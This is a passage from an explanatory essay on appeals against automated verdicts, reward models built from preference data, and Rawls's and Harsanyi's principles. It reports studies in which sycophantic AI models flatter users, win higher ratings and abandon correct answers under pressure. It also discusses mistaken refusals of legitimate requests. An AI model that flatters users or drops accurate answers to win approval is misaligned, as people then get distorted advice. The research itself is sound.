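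Both cases are also well known because the systems collapsed. A school district that moves its start times by 15 minutes, or an exam board that quietly adjusts its grade boundaries, is unlikely to make national news. The two cases therefore cannot show how often people who approve of such a system later accept its decisions about them.

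## What records of appeals show

Appeal records cover ordinary verdicts that never make the news, unlike the histories of Boston's timetable and England's grades. These records measure acceptance by whether people challenge a verdict.

Many people endorse social media moderation, in which platforms remove or restrict posts and accounts that break their rules. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a Danish government report by the Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, cites a 2024 survey in which 59% of Danes agreed that public conversations need moderation and 9% disagreed. In another survey that year, 69% wanted platforms to moderate false claims more, even if this limited free expression. But two in three did not trust the platforms to be the best judges of what to moderate. Someone who holds both views can consistently appeal against a removal, because she endorses moderation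 but not how the platform does it.

### How many people appeal and how many succeed

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to publish figures on moderation and complaints twice a year. According to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and other items in the EU between January and June 2025, not counting advertisements and items for sale. It removed 81% of them automatically. Users made 2.25 million complaints about removals, and Facebook restored 786,034 items after a complaint. Users appealed about 9.5% of removals, and about 35% of the appeals succeeded.

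These rates are approximate because some complaints concerned earlier removals. The total may also leave out items that Facebook removed after users reported them as illegal, but there were only about 121,000 of those.

Health insurance offers a comparison. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance for older and disabled people, funded largely by the US government, and often require approval before treatment. The health research organisation KFF (2025) analysed the insurers' reports to the government in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023*. Insurers fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests in 2023, or 6.4%. Few refusals led to an appeal, but most appeals succeeded at least in part.

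| Unfavourable verdicts | Period | Automated | Appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook content removals, EU | January–June 2025 | 81% | 9.5% | 35% |
| Facebook account closures, EU | January–June 2025 | 97% | 3.5% | 23% |
| Medicare Advantage refusals, US | 2023 | Not recorded | 11.7% | 81.7% |

The insurance figures combine refusals that involved software with those that did not, so they show how people respond to refusals in general. Doctors can also appeal for their patients, so an appeal does not always reflect the patient's own decision.

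Users in the EU appealed against 165 million moderation decisions across all platforms in the DSA's first two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the second half of 2025, the success rate was 69% at LinkedIn, 46% at TikTok, 30% at Facebook and 6% at X, as Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati calculated from the companies' reports. X's rate is low partly because three in four complaints never reached a decision. Among those that did, the rate would be about 24%.

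Reported success rates can differ even for the same platform and period. The Danish report gives YouTube a success rate of 27%, while Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* gives 9.6%. The Danish figure is based on about 400,000 complaints and Maynard's on 7 million, so the two figures probably cover different kinds of complaint.

### Why the success rate is not the error rate

Suppose a system refuses 100 people. Ten of them appeal and eight win, a success rate of 80%. Even if every appeal reaches the right answer, this shows only that eight refusals were wrong and two were right. The other 90 people did not appeal, and nobody has checked their cases. The share of wrong refusals could therefore be anywhere between:

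- 8 ÷ 100 = 8%, if all 90 unchallenged refusals were right
- (8 + 90) ÷ 100 = 98%, if all 90 were wrong

The Medicare Advantage figures are close to this example. Of every 100 refusals, about 12 led to an appeal and nearly 10 of those appeals succeeded. On the same assumptions, between 10% and 98% of the refusals were wrong. For Facebook's removals, the range is 3% to 94%. The true figures are unlikely to be near the upper limits, but the appeal records alone are not enough to rule that out.

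The success rate of appeals overstates the error rate if people appeal mainly when they have a strong case. It can also understate the error rate if the people a system treats worst are the least able to appeal. An applicant whose refusal arrives in a language she can't read may have an excellent case and never appeal. To estimate the error rate, an office could re-examine 30 of the 90 unchallenged refusals, chosen at random. If three were wrong, the best estimate would be nine wrong refusals among the 90, and 17 among all 100.

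Meta's figures for different kinds of removal show how poorly the number of appeals tracks their success:

| Reason for removal | Automated | Appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 91% | 3% | 94% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 14% | 55% |
| Spam | 99% | 4% | 27% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 23% | 17% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 21% | 12% |

Facebook's users left nearly all the cybersecurity removals unchallenged, which on its own would suggest that they accepted them, but almost everyone who appealed got the item back. One possible reason is that most of these removals were of harmful links posted by fake accounts, and a small number were mistakes that affected real people. Of the five kinds of removal in the table, users appealed against the largest share of those for bullying, though they seldom won. People rather than software had made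 most of the bullying decisions, so resentment of machines is unlikely to be the main reason for those appeals. Users may find it more insulting to be called a bully than a spammer.

### Why silence is weak evidence of acceptance

People who don't appeal may agree with the verdict, but they may also be unaware of it, not know that they can appeal, expect to lose or have no time. Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati warns that few complaints could mean either that moderation is fair or that users don't notice it and find the process unclear. In the second half of 2025, TikTok received 64 times as many complaints per user as Snapchat. TikTok also moderated far more per user on its own initiative, so its users were not necessarily 64 times as dissatisfied.

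Asking people directly reveals more disagreement than appeals do. *"Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?"* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of 907 users of the discussion site Reddit, taken a few hours after moderators removed their posts. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, and 37% did not understand the reason for it. Annoyed users may be more likely to answer the survey, and volunteers do much of Reddit's moderation, with help from software. Still, a platform that assumed users who don't appeal agree with its decisions could be wrong about a large share of them.

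The cost of appealing also affects who stays silent. Suppose that getting a post back is worth €6 to its author, that she thinks she has an even chance of winning, and that an appeal would take €2 worth of her time. If appeals are free, she expects to gain €1:

(0.5 × 6) − 2 = 1

If she must also pay a €5 fee, which she gets back only if she wins, she expects to lose €1.50:

(0.5 × 6) − 2 − (0.5 × 5) = −1.5

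She now doesn't appeal, although her opinion of the removal is the same. An author who is 90% sure of winning would still appeal, so the fee could raise the success rate of appeals even if the number of wrong removals stayed the same.

The EU considered such a fee for the independent bodies that hear disputes outside court. The first draft of the DSA would have charged users to complain and refunded them if they won, according to *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026). The final law made the fee optional, and all eleven bodies are now free to users. Sullivan and colleagues argue that free access encourages quantity over quality. They work with a group of platforms, and platforms have to pay for the disputes.

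The design of the appeal form also affects how many people appeal. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports that in October 2025 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta's process made it difficult for users to explain why they disagreed with a decision. Meta denied breaking the law. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* states that on 30 November 2026 the Commission made binding Meta's commitments to simplify complaints on Facebook and Instagram. Meta has four months to carry them out. If appeals then increase, the easier process will be a more likely explanation than a sudden fall in acceptance.

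### What people object to when they appeal

Like the wrongly refused benefit applicant, a user who appeals may be right that the system made an error. If Facebook's software wrongly labels her holiday photograph as pornography, she can get it restored and still fully support the rule against pornography.

Other appeals challenge the rule or the system. In *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) analysed what people wrote when they contested a moderation decision. Some disputed the decision itself, while others objected to moderation as a goal, to automation or to inconsistent enforcement. These objections can be told apart only by reading the written explanations, so a total of 2.25 million complaints cannot show how many users opposed the rules. Vaccaro and other researchers later held design workshops with people from communities that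 had had problems with moderation. Participants also wanted better representation, clearer communication and more compassion, which restoring a post does not provide.

Some appeals have no merit. Maynard counts 1.65 million suspensions in the second half of 2025 for repeatedly making clearly unfounded complaints, almost all at YouTube. But the platforms decide which complaints are unfounded, so the count doesn't independently measure how often users are wrong.

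A successful appeal does not prove that the original verdict was unreasonable. A doctor may win an insurance appeal by sending a test result that was missing from the first request. Meta cautions that not every restored item was an error and that not every error leads to a restoration. It uses the share of automated actions it later reversed as an indicator of accuracy. That share was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined. For Facebook content, it ranged by language from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese.

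A shortage of moderators may not explain the Maltese figure, because languages with fewer moderators did not always have higher rates. Meta later reported having only one moderator who spoke Maltese, but it had two for Latvian, where the rate was 10.2%, and 2,961 for Spanish, where it was 20.6%. Differences in how often people appeal or in what they post could explain part of this pattern.

### Appeals to an independent body

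A platform reviewing its own decision may be reluctant to admit a mistake. Independent bodies should be less biased, but few disputes reach them. Maynard counts 14,989 in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints that the platforms decided themselves.

Success rates at these bodies look very high, mainly because platforms often fail to send the disputed content. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) covers more than 10,000 decisions, 88% of which went in the user's favour. In 72% of all decisions, the Centre found for the user by default because the platform had not supplied the content. When it could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time.

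Even the 59% includes disputes about posts that a platform had left up after somebody reported them, in which the person complaining was usually not the one who had written the post. Among people whose own content the platform had removed, 52% won after a review. For suspended accounts, the figure was 35%, based on fewer than 150 decisions. The success rate for people directly affected by a decision is therefore well below 88%, and it covers only the few who took their case that far.

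Winning may also change nothing, because these decisions do not bind the platform. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports figures from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin where Eder and Russo work. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok, but in fewer than 7% of cases against Meta's platforms. A Facebook user who knows this might reasonably not appeal a verdict she thinks is wrong.

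### Rights to an explanation and human review in the EU

EU law gives people some rights to contest verdicts whether or not they endorsed the system. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), platforms must tell users when they remove or restrict content and give specific reasons, as the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* explains. Users can then complain to the platform, which must not decide the complaint by automated means alone. They can also go to an independent body or to court. The Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA* (November 2026) lists five problem areas, including how platforms tell users about the independent bodies.

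The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers automated decisions more broadly. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as an automatic refusal of credit. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*, adopted in September 2026, keep to this framework and add that even a platform's automated choice of what to show someone might count as such a decision if it could have serious consequences.

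The EU's AI Act, which is taking effect in stages, also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems. High-risk systems include those that assess eligibility for public benefits, but not those used for ordinary content moderation.

Published records make it hard to tell how much human attention an appeal receives. In the second half of 2025, Instagram's median time for handling a complaint was about 12 minutes, while X's was more than four days. Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati notes that the platforms' reports do not show whether people or algorithms reviewed the complaints.

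## What preference data for AI records about personal outcomes

Unlike people who appeal against a verdict, most of the people whose judgements train AI systems have not received one. Developers either ask people to vote on general principles or show them specific responses and ask which is better. Voting on a principle is a form of endorsement. Choosing between two responses looks more like reacting to a verdict, but the responses often answer somebody else's question.

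### Votes on general principles

Some developers train a model with a written list of principles, called a constitution, and replace many human ratings with AI-generated critiques and comparisons based on the list. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) drew up such a list from public votes and used it to train a version of a model from the AI company Anthropic.

The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, chosen to represent the population by age, gender, income and region, and left out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass / unsure" on short statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and could add statements of their own. They cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant suggestions, which left 275 statements.

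The researchers then divided the voters into two groups with different voting patterns and scored each statement:

score = (share of group A who agreed) × (share of group B who agreed)

A statement that 90% of each group supported would score 0.81, while one that everyone in group A and 60% of group B supported would score 0.60. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the first would enter the constitution.

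This method protects groups that already object to a principle, but not people who object only after seeing how it affects their own requests, because the voting ended before the model existed. A novelist might agree that an AI should not say racist things, then later find that the chatbot will not write her villain's lines.

### Rankings that OpenAI used to revise its rules

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes public feedback as one source of revisions, and its *Collective alignment* (2025) reports an early attempt to gather such feedback from about 1,000 people in 19 countries.

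Each of these people saw between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four possible responses to each one and explained the ranking. They did not vote on the Model Spec or read it. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, add that the prompts were synthetic and came from a hypothetical user. In one, a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued, and the participants who ranked the responses were neither that manager nor the women who might apply.

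*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) explains that OpenAI asked for a second ranking, by what would be best for the world overall. Comparing the two rankings could show whether people separate their own taste from the general good, but not how they respond to a bad result, because neither ranking had consequences for them.

OpenAI had an AI model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, and the participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI changed the Spec in response to some of them, but did not ask the participants whether they supported the new wording. The 80% is therefore indirect evidence of endorsement, because someone can prefer the response that a rule would favour without approving of the rule.

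OpenAI also acknowledges that participants judged each behaviour in isolation. For example, they could judge a response containing erotica without considering children's safety. In that case the data leaves out third parties, who suffer harms that the rater and the user may not notice.

### Who compares responses for reward models

Annotators compare responses to train a reward model. They typically receive few instructions, which leaves them a lot of freedom to decide what "better" means, as Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*.

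Annotators are a varied group. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that crowd-workers and volunteers produced early public datasets, with limited quality control. A data-labelling company hired 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, at $28 to $90 an hour, for the newer dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). These annotators talked to a model about something related to their values and ranked its responses by personal preference alone.

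| Source of judgements | Who answered | What they judged | Their own stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 1,002 US adults | Short general principles | They might use such a chatbot one day |
| OpenAI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Responses to a hypothetical user | They did not ask the question |
| *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* | 3,603 paid annotators in five countries | Responses in their own conversations | They received the response during paid work |

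Annotators who start their own conversations receive the responses they rate, and a rude or unhelpful one may annoy them, but that is different from being refused a loan. If a bank later uses the model to assess applications, the model's training data will contain judgements from people who read its responses, and perhaps none from anyone it turned down.

### How a reward model turns choices into scores

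Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which relates people's choices to numerical scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of responses A and B, the probability that a person prefers A is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 1 gives about 73%. Developers adjust the scores until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. They then train the AI system to produce high-scoring responses while keeping it close to an earlier version of itself.

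The benefit office shows what this procedure leaves out. Suppose that all 1,000 applicants have learned their results and that each compares the automated system (A) with the clerks (B). The 950 who were paid sooner choose the automated system, and the 50 who were wrongly refused choose the clerks. The probability of preferring A is then 0.95, and the formula gives:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.95 ÷ 0.05) = ln 19 ≈ 2.94

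Nothing in this calculation depends on how much a refused applicant loses. If the loss rises from 400 to 4,000, the same 50 people make the same choice:

| | Each refused applicant loses 400 | Each refused applicant loses 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to the 950 | 28,500 | 28,500 |
| Loss to the 50 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Total effect | +8,500 | −171,500 |
| Prefer the automated system after learning their result | 950 | 950 |
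| Reward difference | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| Would prefer it beforehand, judging by expected money | 1,000 | 0 |

The automated system does more harm than good once the loss exceeds 570, but its score stays the same. An AI system trained on these choices would recommend the automated system whether or not the loss exceeds 570.

The last row shows that the timing of the question matters. Before the results, each applicant weighs a 5% chance of losing 4,000 against a 95% chance of gaining 30, so the size of the loss affects everybody's choice. Afterwards, its size matters only to people who would have chosen the clerks anyway. But asking earlier helps only if applicants know the risk. If a survey describes the system as "faster" and leaves out the wrongful refusals, applicants would approve the system whether the loss was 400 or 4,000.

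Missing answers make the problem worse. If only half of the refused applicants respond, perhaps because the rest have stopped dealing with the office, the split becomes 950 to 25 and the reward difference rises to ln 38, about 3.64. The system then looks better because some of the people it harmed didn't respond.

Some developers ask how strongly a person prefers a response, so an applicant could answer "much better" or "slightly better". This adds some information, but an applicant who lost 400 and one who lost 4,000 might both choose "much better", as might someone who was paid three weeks early.

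### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model. In the benefit office, the hidden context is whether the system refused the person answering.

They illustrate the problem with an imaginary chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. Most customers gain slightly, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

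With unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs of options, a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula provably ranks options in the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count. Under this rule, each voter ranks all the options, and an option earns one point for every option ranked below it.

Suppose the benefit office adds the option of software with appeals. Appeals reduce the loss from a wrongful refusal from 400 to 100, and the office funds them by charging every applicant 1. Applicants rank the options after learning their results. The 950 rank the software without appeals first, because they did not need one, then the software with appeals, then the clerks. The 50 rank them in the opposite order.

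| Option | Points from the 950 | Points from the 50 | Total | Average effect per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software without appeals | 1,900 | 0 | 1,900 | +8.5 |
| Software with appeals | 950 | 50 | 1,000 | +22.5 |
| Clerks | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The reward model would rank the software without appeals highest because people who did not need an appeal outnumber those who did, and they prefer to avoid the charge of 1. Yet the software with appeals is worth far more to the average applicant.

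The Borda count can reject the option that a majority prefers. If 60 people rank three options A, B, C and 40 people rank them B, C, A, option B gets 140 points and A gets 120, although 60% prefer A to B. A minority can therefore defeat an option by ranking it last. But the count depends only on the order of the options, so it treats a gap of 1 and a gap of 4,000 between neighbouring options the same.

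Siththaranjan and his co-authors also prove that a method that uses only comparisons cannot always rank options correctly by average benefit, no matter how sophisticated it is or how many comparisons it has. In the benefit office example, this is because losses of 400 and 4,000 produce identical data.

The problem generally disappears if hidden influences add the same kind of random variation to every option, because the reward model then ranks the options by their average benefit. An annotator's mood might have this effect, making her a little generous or a little harsh toward everything she reads. But the problem can remain when only one option can cause a rare, severe loss, because that risk doesn't affect every option in the same way.

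Giving more weight to strong feelings has risks too. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could do harm, and a system that rewarded claims of great loss would encourage people to exaggerate. They also note that the Borda count already gives people a reason to misreport their preferences.

Their proposed remedy estimates a range of scores for each response instead of just one. They tested it on data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The responses themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in the helpfulness data and 0.77 in the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 when the two were combined. The method can thus reveal that annotators disagree for some unrecorded reason. In the benefit office, it could alert the developers to the dissenting 5%, but the developers would still have to ask those people what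 they had lost.

### Whether people who want honesty reward flattery

Some of the best evidence on how people rate responses about themselves concerns sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments. In one, 804 people read about a conflict in which others had judged the user to be in the wrong, along with a randomly assigned response that either supported the user or did not. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not.

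Participants rated the quality of the sycophantic responses about 9% higher than that of the other responses, both in the imagined conflict (0.64 points on a seven-point scale, 95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.97) and in their own (0.46 points, 0.27 to 0.66). Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. After discussing their own conflict with it, they were more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make amends.

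Personal involvement did not visibly increase the preference for flattery, but the experiments also differed in other ways, so they do not isolate its effect. The first experiment suggests that annotators can favour a flattering response even when it flatters somebody else, so replacing users with uninvolved annotators may not remove the bias.

The results also don't show that people want flattery more than honesty. Each participant received only one kind of response and may have believed that the AI was giving a fair opinion. Someone who wants honest advice could rate "you did nothing wrong" highly because she thinks it is true. A better test would show her that the same AI had also told the other person in the argument that he was right. If her rating stayed high, honesty would matter less to her than flattery.

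Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one AI model. They left one unchanged, told a second to be mildly agreeable and a third to be strongly agreeable, and told a fourth, the "objective" version, to put accuracy before agreement. When a simulated user kept pressing for a different answer to factual questions, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the unchanged one 59.6% and the strongly agreeable one 8.7%.

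The researchers then randomly assigned each participant one version. Two hundred people discussed topics such as a four-day working week, and 198 others wanted feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the unchanged one. The quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions.

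Naveed and Fain contrast this with an international survey in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. But different people answered that survey, so the contrast does not show that anyone contradicted themselves. Participants also couldn't see the objective version's scores on factual questions. They saw it challenge their opinions on matters without a single correct answer, and a person can find it tiresome when a chatbot argues with her about plastic bags while still wanting true answers about medicine.

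Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in these ratings between the unchanged version and the more agreeable ones. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found no demand for more sycophancy than an ordinary model already has. Its participants rated how useful and enjoyable their conversations were, and said whether they wanted the same chatbot or another for a future task, a choice that was real rather than hypothetical for some of them. The three studies are compatible if people like the current amount of agreement, dislike less of it and do not want more. Companies may already have adjusted their models to what users like.

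Higher ratings in an experiment don't establish how much flattery real training data encourages. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three sets of preference data and finds that the preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, and the preference for validation was often strongest where agreement was appropriate and therefore not flattery. These datasets seem to encourage flattery to a limited degree, which varies with the subject and the instructions to annotators.

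### Whether people mark down refusals of their own requests

Someone who thinks AI should refuse dangerous requests might still give an AI a low rating when it refuses hers. None of these studies tested this by asking people about a restriction and then refusing one of their requests. The closest evidence compares what people mention in general with what they mention when choosing a response.

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) counts words related to several themes in two collections of text. In one, before talking to any model, people described the principles AI should follow. In the other, annotators explained why they preferred one response to another.

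| Theme | General statements | Reasons for specific choices |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 10.7% | 2.5% |
| Fairness | 11.5% | 0.7% |
| Facts and accuracy | 33.1% | 25.1% |
| Directness | 8.3% | 14.2% |

Safety came up about four times as often in the general statements as in comments on actual responses. Different groups wrote the two sets of texts, so the gap doesn't show that people support restrictions less when they judge actual responses. Bell and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that ordinary requests seldom raise questions of safety. An annotator comparing two explanations of photosynthesis has no reason to mention weapons. When models already avoid harmful responses, annotators also have fewer of them to complain about.

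The omission can still affect training, because developers who derive principles only from specific choices may miss rules that people care about but rarely need. Bell and his co-authors produced one constitution from specific choices alone and another that also used the general statements, then asked 51 people to compare them. Of these, 41 preferred the second constitution for their own use, and 40 preferred it for governing AI across the US population.

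In this case, the same people answered both questions, and they wanted almost the same things for themselves as for everyone. But they were comparing two lists of principles, and neither had yet stopped them from doing anything.

Hitzig and her co-authors also came close to asking the same people two kinds of question. In their original study, participants rated criteria for a good response, such as whether it should give both sides of an argument. Later, 685 of them ranked new responses to prompts they had seen before, and 297 new participants also ranked responses. In both groups, responses that met the criteria better won a little over 60% of the comparisons. Because the researchers scored responses by combining many people's criteria, the result does not show how often individuals preferred a response that failed their own criteria.

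An experiment on refusals would have to separate mistaken refusals from correct ones. A nurse might support a rule against helping people poison someone, then be refused when she asks for the maximum safe dose of a medicine. If she rates that refusal poorly, she may be objecting to the error rather than the rule. Researchers could ask people which requests an AI should refuse, let them make their own requests, and have independent judges decide which refusals were correct. They could then compare how each person rates a correct refusal of their own request with how they rate the same refusal given to a stranger.

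### What other fields can suggest about annotators

Without that experiment, the belief that people mark down correct refusals of their own requests rests mainly on research into other kinds of verdicts. Wang and colleagues found that workers who failed an assessment rated the process as less fair than workers who passed did. A refused chatbot user may react similarly, but her reaction could be much milder because she can rephrase the request or try another chatbot in seconds. It could also be stronger if the refusal implies that she meant harm.

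Research outside AI training also suggests that uninvolved annotators may misjudge the people affected. Dong and colleagues showed that people who did not claim welfare benefits overestimated claimants' willingness to let AI decide their claims. Annotators might make similar mistakes when they rank responses by what is best for the world. To find out, researchers would need rankings from the people affected, such as job applicants in the example of the manager who did not want to hire women.

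The veil of ignorance experiments involved an AI assistant in a harvesting game, but the participants' choices did not train a model. The experiments suggest that developers might get different principles if people voted without knowing whom a rule would favour. Huang's voters were only partly in that position, because they did not know which requests the chatbot would refuse but knew their own politics, religion and occupation.

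The limits of comparison data do not depend on such an inference, because the proofs apply to any reward model that meets their assumptions, whatever its subject. How much harm these limits cause in practice is still unknown. It depends on how often popular responses cause rare, serious losses, which the usual comparisons do not record.

### How often answers change when nothing has happened

People sometimes change their answers even when they receive no verdict. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they could expect to gain, time on the waiting list and number of dependants. Participants had up to ten sessions over two weeks, and the same six pairs of patients appeared in every session. The researchers changed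 the order of the patients and their features to make the repetition harder to notice.

In the larger study, the researchers analysed the answers of 52 people. On pairs where almost everyone favoured the same patient, participants gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the three pairs that divided opinion, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. Only five participants were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

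Carelessness does not seem to be the main reason participants answered inconsistently. They took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 for one pair of patients. They were also less consistent when the two patients were nearly equal by their own priorities, as estimated from all their answers. They may have been wavering over a close decision without changing what they valued.

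People's inconsistent answers affected the models trained on them. Two models trained on different sessions with the same person agreed, on average, on 79.6% of all possible pairs of patients. For simulated people who followed a fixed rule perfectly, the figure was 88.6%. Limited data therefore explained part of the disagreement between models, and inconsistent answers probably explained much of the rest.

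Choices between chatbot responses can be even less stable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people compare the same pairs of responses twice, three days apart. They preferred the same response again 73.9% of the time if they had first called it "much better", and 58.6% of the time if they had called it "slightly better". The researchers used only the "much better" judgements in their later tests. Ten people are too few for precise estimates, but close decisions were also the least stable in the kidney study.

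Random changes of this kind harm a reward model less than a missing loss does. If people waver between two responses, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the responses similar scores, which is reasonable.

They are a bigger problem for anyone trying to measure the gap between endorsement and acceptance. Suppose that a person gives her usual answer to a difficult question 86% of the time, and that her answers in two sessions are independent. The probability that they differ is:

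2 × 0.86 × 0.14 ≈ 0.24

Some of Boerstler's participants were much more consistent than others, which lowers the expected share of changed answers to about 20%. A study that asked such a question before and after a verdict could therefore find that a fifth of people changed their answers, even if the verdict had no effect. If the researchers followed only those who approved at first, every random change would look like a withdrawal of approval. To avoid this, they would need to ask a comparison group the same question twice with no verdict in between.

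## Whether earlier approval or later objection should guide an AI system

An applicant might approve of the benefit office's software in March, then object to it in June after it rejects her application. If the office wants its software to reflect people's judgements, it has to decide how much weight to give each of these two. Experiments can show how often people's judgements change, but not which judgement deserves more authority. Philosophers have long debated a similar question about social institutions, and some now apply their answers to AI.

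### The case for earlier approval

In March, the applicant did not know whether the software would pay or refuse her, so she had to consider both possibilities. In June, she knows she lost, and the change that would suit her might be worse for almost everyone else.

An office that reversed its decision whenever the losing party objected could not settle conflicting claims. If two patients need the only available kidney, the one who goes without can object, but if she were given the kidney, the other patient would have the same objection. Even when nothing is scarce, an office that paid everyone who complained about a refusal would no longer have an eligibility rule.

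John Rawls made impartiality of this kind the basis of *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing principles for their society in an "original position", where a veil of ignorance hides their wealth, talents, social position and beliefs about how to live. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that these people choose principles to advance their own aims, not out of kindness. But because they could end up in any position, they must consider how the principles would affect people in every one. The principles should also be public and able to rank conflicting claims, which a rule of satisfying whoever complains cannot do.

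People's actual approval is rarely impartial in Rawls's sense. A survey respondent who has never claimed a benefit can approve of welfare software without considering that she might be refused, because she has little at stake. Behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, she would not know what she had at stake, so she would have to take that possibility seriously. Much preference data also comes from uninvolved people, and their lack of involvement alone does not give their judgements the authority of a choice behind the veil.

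### Two principles from the same device

The economist John Harsanyi used the same device in the 1950s, before Rawls did, and reached a different principle. Rawls thought that people behind the veil would follow the maximin rule, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and so would judge a society's institutions by how well the worst-off people do under them. Harsanyi thought they should assume an equal chance of being anyone and choose the institutions with the highest average well-being.

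Harsanyi (1975) argued in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* that maximin leads to absurd choices. Someone in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or fly to Chicago for an excellent one. The worst outcome of flying is death in a plane crash, so maximin recommends the dull job however unlikely a crash is. Harsanyi also imagined two patients with pneumonia, one otherwise healthy and the other with terminal cancer, and enough antibiotic for only one of them. Giving priority to the worst-off means treating the cancer patient, who would gain only a few months, although the drug would do the other patient far more good.

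Rawls replied that people behind the veil have no basis for estimating probabilities, so they can't calculate an average. He also argued that every theory is probably wrong in places, so a few counterexamples matter less than which theory is best overall. Harsanyi answered that these counterexamples challenged the theory's most basic principle.

The two principles can lead to different choices of system for the benefit office. The table compares the clerks with each option, including the version in which every applicant pays 1 to fund appeals.

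| Option | Worst result | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 0 | 0 |
| Software without appeals | −400 | +8.5 |
| Software with appeals | −101 | +22.5 |

Maximin favours the clerks, while Harsanyi's principle favours the software with appeals if money is a fair measure of well-being. If a refusal led to eviction, the harm could be far greater than 101, and Harsanyi's principle might also favour the clerks.

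Rawls meant the priority for the worst-off to apply to a society's main institutions, not to every decision an office makes. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the philosopher Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind argues that AI systems now help to run some of those institutions, including welfare and criminal justice, and so should meet Rawls's standards. Even if he is right, the 50 people the software refuses are not necessarily society's worst-off. If the poorest applicants gain most from faster payment, giving priority to the worst-off could support using the software.

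### Agreements that people could keep

Rawls argued that people behind the veil must consider what he called the "strains of commitment" and reject any principle they could not honour if they turned out to be in the worst position under it. Otherwise, they would be agreeing in bad faith. This argument does not depend on maximin, so someone persuaded by Harsanyi's example of the two jobs can still accept it.

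People can stick to a principle even when they dislike the result. But a tenant who would lose her home if the software rejected her application cannot sincerely promise to accept that risk, even if the average applicant benefits.

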